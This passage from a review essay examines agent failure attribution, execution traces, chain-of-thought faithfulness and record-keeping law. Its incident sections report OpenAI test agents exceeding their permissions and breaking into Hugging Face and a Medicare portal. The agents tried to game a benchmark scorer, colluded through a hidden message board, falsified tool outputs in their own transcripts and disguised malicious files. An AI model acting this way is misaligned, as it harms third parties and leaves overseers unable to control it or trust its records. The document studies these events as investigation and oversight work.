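The identical pairs also tested whether judges would answer "insufficient evidence", as the prompt instructed, when a log could not settle the cause. On ambiguous logs that were otherwise detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the judges to rule out other causes before answering lowered the first three rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% but did not change the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to decline to name a cause when the log did contain the answer (34.0%,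 up from 24.3%). A developer therefore can't assume that the log supports an LLM judge's confident diagnosis.

The high scores on these artificial runs don't carry over to natural failures. On 218 of the failures in TraceElephant, the same five models found the decisive step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time, and never found it when the content was hidden. These rates are lower than the 30% Chen and colleagues achieved with GPT-4o, an older model. Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which may have removed important evidence, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

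### Failures that the final answer does not show

A run can go wrong even if its answer is right. In *BTS-AgentBench*, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT, Gemini and Claude Opus models answer questions about sensor readings from buildings and heating systems. To pass, an agent had to give the right number and, depending on the task, also query the right sensor, ask for a missing date, follow a revised request or provide the evidence for its answer.

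Kim and Lee examined 216 failed runs. The final answer failed its check in 93 of them (43.1%) and passed in the other 123, where the failures were visible only in the linked records of the conversation, tool calls and intermediate results. These records also showed further failures in 79 of the 93 runs with a wrong answer, so they added information in 202 runs (93.5%).

For example, some tasks asked the agent to find the sensor with the highest reading in a month and then check the quality of that sensor's data. All 41 successful runs in this comparison checked the right sensor, while 28 of 40 failed runs checked a different one. The report could look plausible even when the agent had checked the wrong sensor.

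The 93.5% depends on the benchmark's rules, which count a missed intermediate requirement as a failure. Two reviewers read 31 of the failed runs using a narrower standard, and both accepted the agent's answers as valid in 30. They disagreed about whether runs had met the full requirements. One said yes for 86 of 87 runs, while the other left 85 undecided. The records are therefore better at showing that an agent skipped a required check than at showing how much this mattered. They also show which requirements failed, but that alone doesn't identify the cause.

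### Turning execution traces into explanations for users

Most of this work is for developers. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a way to explain an agent's run to the person who asked the question.

The method breaks the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, an LLM notes whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met and whether the log contains evidence for it. The evidence can come from the agent's own text or from an outside source, such as a tool's result. Software discards any note that does not point to an entry in the log. If the agent proceeds without evidence, the report labels the requirement "ungrounded". If the log contains evidence that the agent did not act on, the report labels it as missed. An LLM then writes a plain-language explanation from this structured report, without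 using the raw log.

The researchers applied the method to 548 runs of question-answering agents. A person built the same kind of report by hand for 32 of these runs. On average, the method's reports matched 81.6% of the requirements in the human versions, while reports that a model filled in from a single prompt matched only 6.1%. An error in any field made the whole entry wrong, and 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero. The method scored lower (64.4%) on runs from TRAIL. According to Vineis and colleagues, TRAIL's published logs mostly contain the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools.

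Human raters judged all 32 of the method's explanations at least partly faithful to the log and 31 good overall. Of 23 explanations a model wrote directly from the log, the raters judged 11 at least partly faithful and 5 good overall. An LLM judge rated 19 of the same 23 good overall, so the paper's larger comparison, which relies on that judge, is weaker evidence of quality.

The evaluation shows that the explanations describe the log well, but the researchers didn't test whether they help users understand an agent or reject a wrong answer. In experiments on displayed reasoning, people's ratings of an explanation poorly predicted whether it helped them. The method is also limited to what the log contains. In the HR example, a report would probably label the rounding as supported by the old FAQ, whether or not the FAQ caused it.

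### Why a full log often isn't enough

Trace length is one reason judges miss most decisive steps in natural failures, because a small early error can be many steps away from its first visible effect. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge found 8% of early decisive steps, 19% of middle ones and 52% of late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes, such as dividing up a task badly, only become visible when later steps fail.

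Logs may also be too long for a model to take in. When Vineis and colleagues asked a model to explain runs directly from the log, it failed to produce an explanation for 18% of them, even after 20 attempts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *TraceSIR* that a single task can involve thousands of tool calls. Their system shortens overlong steps before looking for the cause, and expert raters scored its reports on 150 failures 9.7% higher on average than reports by Claude Code. The experts rated the quality of the reports, so the scores don't show how often the named causes were right. Shortening a step can also remove the detail that would explain the failure.

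Agents also communicate in ordinary language, so they can misunderstand each other without triggering an error message. Suppose a planner asks for "the latest sales figures" and a searcher returns last year's total, although figures for the first half of this year are available. The planner's request may have been too vague, or the searcher may not have checked for newer figures. In conventional software, a function that requires a date would often immediately reject a call without one, but here the log would show both steps as completed without an error.

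The right label may be disputed in such cases, so some of the judge's "wrong" answers may be reasonable. Who&When splits Magentic-One's choice of the next agent into several steps, whereas TraceElephant counts each call to the model as one step. A judge that finds the right event may therefore name a neighbouring step and get no credit, though its answer could still save a developer most of the search.

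Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults by changing the recorded links between steps, a simple check for altered links found every fault and required no understanding of the task.

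A low score can also be due to the judge. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that models already have much of the information needed to find the failing step but do not express it well in their answers. Better judges might therefore find more causes in the same logs.

They would still have no record of what happened inside the model that failed. In the bridge example, a full log shows that the searcher received a page with 1932 on it and reported 1923. It doesn't show whether the model swapped the digits, took the date from its training or mixed it up with another date on the page. To find out, developers would have to change the page in the logged input and rerun the step.

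## Incident investigations and legal duties to keep records

Researchers who benchmark failure attribution give a judge one log and tell it that the run failed, but investigators of a real incident have to work out which logs matter. Sometimes nobody knows about the failure until someone reads the logs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

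### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit a specified software weakness. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

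Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their main records were a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The message board copy had about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, which OpenAI normally withholds.

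METR concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also reconstructed the sequence of events. The main board started on the evening of 8 July, and an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. On 11 July hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran commands on a Hugging Face server. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

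The transcripts had no times for individual actions, whereas a standard span has a start and end time. METR therefore had to estimate this timeline from moments when an agent happened to be shown the current time, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### How complete the records were

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack and could find the sender of only three in this set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

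It then supplied a broader set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR tested this set by trying to trace 100 random messages to their source. It found the exact action that had sent the message in 93 cases, only the probable sender in six, and neither in one. METR concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

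METR needed the broader set of transcripts to discover that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. An investigator who accepts a company's selection of logs may therefore miss an important finding and have no sign that any logs are missing. METR could measure how much was missing because it could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board.

### What rested on actions and what on reasoning

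| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Stored messages, matched to transcripts |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, classified by an LLM |
| Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers | OpenAI's reconstruction of the agents' actions |
| Most agents wanted information about how the benchmark scored them | Reasoning text, classified by an LLM |
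| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Reasoning text |
| No agent found to have considered alerting a human did so | Reasoning text and actions |

Records other than reasoning text linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. This is strong evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately.

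The agents' motive is harder to establish. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would grade them. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It labeled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 and solutions or runs for about 30. METR did not check the labels in detail and says that the two motives were often hard to separate.

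An agent could download a private dataset with either motive, so the downloads alone can't show which one it had. Other actions support METR's account. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out the answers the benchmark expected. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them, although another agent's run might still have shown them how to make a solution look legitimate.

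Reasoning text can omit what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed, so METR's account is stronger where the agents' messages and actions match their reasoning. The reasoning is most useful for showing what the agents knew. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and a list of commands could not have shown that it knew this. The absence of a thought from the text is weaker evidence. METR found little reasoning about hiding from people, yet some agents gave malicious files harmless descriptions.

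### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a tool call whose recorded command or output was false. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". METR's search missed some cases METR knew about from other sources, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. It found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript.

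The two reports are hard to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, while METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had provided. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but neither report explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. An execution trace is weaker evidence when the agent can access the software that writes it.

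### What METR could not determine

METR does not know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, though it suspects that an outside process ended their runs. It could not tell whether those agents would have succeeded in cheating, or whether other agents used the administrator credentials they obtained on 13 July. After that date, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, but this was outside the investigation's scope, and METR had no transcripts of it.

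The volume of text also limited what METR could verify. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When it summarized how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless title, it did not make clear that this was deceptive.

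Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with METR, six of them close to ones METR had already published. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. It allowed METR to publish 30 passages of raw reasoning, but METR paraphrased others, and readers can't check the paraphrases against the original words. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text.

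METR did not examine how training produced the behaviour, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed old chains of thought and found that probing of forbidden infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to investigate such causes too and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

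### Warnings that OpenAI had recorded

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour well before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

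According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time about the message board or its significance, although responders had seen one in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The logs had made the information available in June, but it did not reach people who would have stopped the evaluation.

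OpenAI now has models monitor chains of thought during training and testing. The company estimates that its current system, which it expanded after learning what to look for, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates from documents released to the Australian parliament:

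| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the access in August, while reviewing incidents from training after the Hugging Face case. So OpenAI had a record of the run from June, but nobody had checked it for incidents until August. OpenAI then waited four weeks before telling anyone. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was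 a mistake.

In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. His testimony could mean either that the agency's portal kept no useful log or that nobody had searched its records.

Reviewing all the records after an incident is expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was examining about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Monitoring a run as it happens is faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

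### Why cases do not give rates

These reports show that agents can cooperate without permission, that they can falsify parts of their own records, and that a company can hold evidence of an intrusion for weeks without noticing. One well-documented case is enough to establish that each of these can happen, but not how often.

To calculate how often an event happens, investigators must know the number of runs in which it could have happened. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, or 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board. METR puts the share above 90% for agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents was a few per cent at most. OpenAI withheld the exact total. All of these runs also came from a test with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, a setup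 that customers do not normally use.

The number of known incidents also depends on which companies search their records. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, most likely because it searched its old runs after July. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusions into Australian government websites. A company that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, could also say it had found no intrusions.

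### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and grading exams, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it |
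|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | Deployer |

Under Article 12, logs are for identifying risks and major changes to the system, and for monitoring how it performs in use. The article lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it does not expressly require logging the full prompt, the retrieved passages or the results of tool calls. A log of times and errors might satisfy the article for some systems, but investigators could seldom use it to explain a wrong answer.

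Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in the Act except critical infrastructure. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

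None of these articles requires a company to display a chain of thought, cite sources or hand over an execution trace. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant after a system scores her CV 3 out of 10. The employer could explain that it rejected everyone below 5 and that she scored low because she lacked a required qualification. If it took the reason for the score from the model's displayed reasoning, it might unknowingly give her an unfaithful account. The article does not say how a deployer should check such an account.

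These duties probably wouldn't apply to the HR assistant if it only answered questions about leave. If the firm used it to decide how much leave people received, the firm would have to consider whether it counted as a system for making decisions about working conditions.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Omnibus has delayed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the other three articles, and the European Commission's original proposal delayed only the chapter on high-risk systems. Lawyers could therefore argue that this right already applies, but it would be hard to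 use before the rules that define a high-risk system take effect.

The Act probably would not have required logs of the agents that entered Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. The four articles concern high-risk systems in use, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 instead provides for independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. A duty to keep logs does not ensure that anyone reads them, and in both incidents the evidence had existed for weeks before OpenAI understood it. An auditor could test whether a company reads its records and acts on its alerts.

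The value of such an audit will depend on access. METR's first sets of transcripts held less than a third of the relevant activity, and METR discovered this only because it also had the message board. An auditor who sees only the records the company selects could not check for gaps this way. OpenAI also let METR request data but not search its systems directly, so METR relied on OpenAI's statements for several facts, including that nothing important had happened on the board between 26 June and 6 July.

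### How long to keep records

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in the Medicare case, where OpenAI found the intrusion after 54 days. Deleting transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked. But OpenAI's wider review goes back to November 2025, 11 months before the hearing, and six months of logs would have included nothing from before April.

Keeping everything for years conflicts with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act does not apply where data protection law requires something different. An employee who asks the HR assistant about leave may mention an illness or a pregnancy, and if content logging is on, the log would keep those words along with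 the FAQ passage that developers need.

Stored data is also a security risk. OpenAI reports that agents in a later run used material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache to gain administrator access. A long-lived archive of prompts and tool results may contain passwords as well as personal details.

Operators can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of a record for different periods. The HR firm could delete employees' messages after six months but keep the dated versions of its handbook and FAQ, which contain no personal data, for much longer. It could also keep span names, times and document identifiers. If an employee disputed an old answer, the firm could find out which documents the assistant had retrieved and their wording at the time, but not exactly what she had asked. Deleting the content would hinder an investigation more if the application were an agent that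 chooses its own steps, since judges in Zhu and Pu's experiment almost never found the faulty step without the content.

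## Comparisons of system design and model size

The claim that transparency depends more on system design than on model size is obviously true in its weakest form. If a firm never logged its HR assistant's prompts, switching to a larger model won't recover them. The strongest form is that, for every kind of record, changing the retrieval, prompts, search depth, logging or interface while keeping the same model can improve the records more than switching to a model with more parameters while keeping the same design.

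The best evidence against this would come from several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way. If moving up in size improved the records more than any realistic change of design, the claim would be false. It would also be in trouble if the effect of a design change depended heavily on the model. In an invented example, researchers run a small and a large model with two search settings and measure the share of citations that have support:

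| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Short search | 70% | 80% |
| Long search | 20% | 60% |

For a builder who starts with the small model and the short search, changing the search moves the score by 50 points and changing the model moves it by 10. For a builder who starts with the large model and the long search, changing the search moves the score by 20 points and changing the model moves it by 40. Whether design or size matters more here therefore depends on the system the builder starts with.

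Training complicates the comparison because two models of the same size can behave very differently if they were trained differently. Application builders usually use models that someone else has trained, so training is not usually part of system design. Evidence that training matters more than size therefore doesn't show that system design matters more than size. When a more capable model behaves differently from a less capable one, the cause could be its size or its training. Outsiders can't isolate the effect of size in the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because these companies don't publish the models' sizes.

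### Citations from 14 models

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models in a deep research agent that could search the web. The researchers work for PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting and consulting firm. A program picked out each sentence with its citation and tried to load the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. These are the results for eight of the models:

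| Model | Questions answered with citations | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
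| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but factual support ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who only checks that a link opens on a relevant page would miss most of the errors.

The scores don't consistently follow the companies' product tiers. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line, yet Haiku 4.5 scored 17 points above Sonnet 4.5 and 15 above the newer Opus 4.6, though 8 below Opus 4.5. At OpenAI, the small model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 20 points below GPT-5.2. Product tiers are only a rough guide to size, and these models also differ in training.

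The comparison may also have used fewer questions than the 130 that Onweller and colleagues describe. No whole number of successes out of 130 gives a rate of 83.3% or 93.3%, but 30 questions, or a multiple of 30, could produce all 14 rates. If there were 30 questions, the results for Pixtral Large come from five reports, since it succeeded 16.7% of the time.

The models also differed in how much they searched. The three open-weight models made between 7 and 60 tool calls and the closed ones between 73 and 211, which may explain some of the other differences between models.

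### Raising the limit on tool calls

Onweller and colleagues also ran the more useful experiment for the claim about design, in which they kept the model and changed one setting. They capped the number of tool calls at seven different levels for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the shares of citations that supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
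| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's abstract reports an average fall of "approximately 42%", which is the average of 62 and 22 percentage points. At every setting, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

Changing the search depth changed GPT-5.4's score by 62 points, more than the 52-point gap between the best and worst of the 14 models. This is the strongest single result for the claim about design. But the same change altered Opus 4.6's score by only 22 points, so the effect of search depth depends on the model, much as in the invented example. Nobody outside the two companies can check whether model size is the reason.

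Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which source said what as they read more. But the scoring could explain part of the fall. The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words, when it assessed the topic. The paper doesn't specify whether the factual check used the same shortened text. If it did, the judge would have rejected any fact from further down a page. This would lower every score, but especially those of long searches if those agents drew on longer documents or finer details.

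The judge also scored each citation separately. If a sentence gives a bridge's opening date and its cost, and cites one page for each, both citations fail because neither page supports the whole sentence. An agent that has read fifty pages probably combines sources like this more often than one that has read two. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report with more connecting text between citations would have scored worse.

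Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. Mistakes at a steady rate would have pushed the scores closer together, not caused a fall. However, the judge had to fail any claim it was uncertain about, and longer searches may produce more detailed claims. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand but do not report its error rate or name.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the number of citations may have been small. The paper doesn't report that number, but the smallest one consistent with GPT-5.4's percentage with two calls is 14 citations, 11 of them supported. With 14 citations, the true rate could be between about 52% and 92%. Even then, GPT-5.4's fall to 17% is much too large to be due to chance. The fall for Opus 4.6 could be due to chance if its counts were equally small, although its scores dropped at nearly every step.

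Longer searches therefore probably lower the share of supported citations, but nobody has measured well by how much. Repeating the factual check with whole pages, and letting the judge read all of a sentence's sources together, could settle most of the doubts.

A longer search can also lower the share of supported citations while increasing their number. The smallest counts that fit GPT-5.4's results with 50 calls are 142 citations, 54 of them supported. If these counts are right and both settings covered the same questions, the longer search produced five times as many supported citations as the shorter one, but also raised the number of unsupported ones from 3 to 88. A builder who shortens the search to improve the score may get a less thorough report.

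### Replacing one written step

Displayed reasoning allows a cleaner test of size, because several developers publish models in a range of sizes. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open-weight models, one of them a compressed copy of another. Each model had to track four letters in four numbered boxes through a list of instructions that swapped the boxes' contents. It had to write out all four boxes after every swap and then give the final arrangement.

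The experimenter knows the right arrangement at every step and can replace one with a wrong one. The model then continues from there. In this invented example, the replacement comes at step 2:

| Step | Model's own reasoning | Reasoning with one step replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (replaced) |
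| 3. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |

If the model answers D C B A, it has followed the edit. If it answers B C D A, it has recovered the correct sequence, either by reworking the earlier swaps or by having kept track of them internally. Any other answer is simply wrong. Each model worked on 1,800 problems with between 2 and 24 swaps, and Xin counted how often the continuation and answer followed the edit:

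| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 16–18% (0.6B) | 91–93% (4B) | 97–100% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 27% (1B) | 85% (4B) | 98% (12B) |
| Llama 3 | 7% (1B) | 29% (3B) | 73% (8B) |

B stands for billions of parameters. The Qwen3 ranges cover the versions before and after the final stage of training. When Xin counted only problems where the model had got the steps before the edit right by itself, that stage changed the rate by no more than 3 points for models of 4B and larger.

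How often a model followed the edit was even more closely related to its capability than to its size. Across the 25 models, this rate had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the point of the edit. Llama 3.1 8B is more than four times as large as Qwen3 1.7B, but it was slightly worse at the task and followed the edit less often (73%, against 85% for the Qwen3 model after final training).

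Part of this link is built into the measure, because a model must carry out all the remaining swaps correctly to follow an edit. A model that gets each swap right 90% of the time will complete ten in a row only 35% of the time, even if it relies entirely on what it has written. Small models mostly failed by losing track of the boxes, not by ignoring their reasoning. Qwen3 0.6B recovered the correct sequence in only 3% to 4% of runs and gave some other wrong sequence in 55% to 77%.

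Xin tried to remove this effect by counting only the problems where the model had made no mistakes before the edit. The rate still rose with size among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well. But a model can get the early steps right and still get later ones wrong, so the correction is incomplete. It would be better to compare the rate with how often the same model finishes correctly without an edit.

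The firmer finding is that no model of any size recovered the correct sequence in more than 6% of runs. When the models had to answer immediately, without written steps, every model that could otherwise do the task did no better than guessing (about 4%) on problems with four or more swaps.

With ordinary questions, a model has more ways to reach an answer without relying on the text. The replacement in the box task is a possible arrangement, so nothing about it looks wrong. In a sum, a capable model can notice a mistake and recalculate, because the original numbers are still in the question. Xin cites work by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which larger models lost much less accuracy when the experimenters inserted errors into mathematical reasoning. A larger model could therefore follow an edit more often than a smaller one in the box task, but less often in the HR assistant's calculation.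 Xin's largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3's "thinking" mode was switched off, so the results may not extend to current reasoning models.

### Why larger models sometimes depend less on their reasoning

Lanham and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in 2023. They asked models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters each question with and without a chain of thought, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 13B model's answer more often than the 175B model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer answers in larger models and on easier sums.

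They concluded that a builder who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. Size would then matter, but in the opposite way from what people usually expect.

However, matching answers don't show that a model ignored its reasoning, because it may get a question right both with and without reasoning. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the 175B model was right 96% of the time in both conditions, so its two answers had to match on at least 92% of the questions, however closely it followed its reasoning.

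*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the comparison on three other model families and found a second problem, which affects weak models. A model that always picks option A will give the same answer with and without reasoning every time, so it appears to ignore its reasoning completely. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the options and checking how often the model picks the same letter:

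```
corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning
                  / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

always picks A:             100% / 100% = 1.0
knows most of the answers:   80% /  25% = 3.2
```

In this invented example, the uncorrected figures (100% and 80%) suggest that the weak model depends less on its reasoning, while the corrected figures suggest that the strong model does. In the paper, a linear fit on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected scores, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected ones. This result casts doubt on whether the measure captures faithfulness at all.

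The original pattern partly held after the correction. Among the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, the larger models still depended less on their reasoning. But the size at which dependence started to fall varied between model families, at about 1B in one and below 7B in another, so 13B is not a general threshold.

The results from Lanham and colleagues and from Xin are compatible if a model's dependence on its written reasoning varies with how hard the task is for that model. A larger model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so its reasoning is more often redundant, but it still needs the written steps on long enough tasks. On Xin's shortest problems, which had only two swaps, Qwen3's accuracy without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6B parameters to 58% at 14B, so larger models will probably depend less on their text for these problems, though Xin didn't test this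 separately.

Accuracy can distort comparisons in the other direction too. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and found that 69% of the unfaithful ones led to wrong answers. Whether an answer was wrong predicted unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any of the automatic measures they tested, though an LLM judge did better. By such labels, a larger model could look more faithful simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Researchers who compare model sizes should therefore report faithfulness separately for correct and incorrect answers.

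### Whether larger models disclose more

The box task measures dependence rather than disclosure, so a rise in dependence with model size is no reason to expect larger models to mention more of what influenced them.

Young found almost no relationship between size and disclosure in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Size is ambiguous for many of them because they use only some of their parameters for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. Young measured size by the number of active parameters, which accounted for 7% of the variation in disclosure rates. With so few models, however, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

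Comparisons within families are more informative, but there are few of them:

| Models | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B and OLMo 32B | 56.9% and 81.0% | 80.2% and 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B and the newer Qwen3.5-27B | 56.3% and 68.3% | 66.5% and 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and the newer V3.2-Speciale, both with 37B active | 74.8% and 89.9% | 94.8% and 97.6% |

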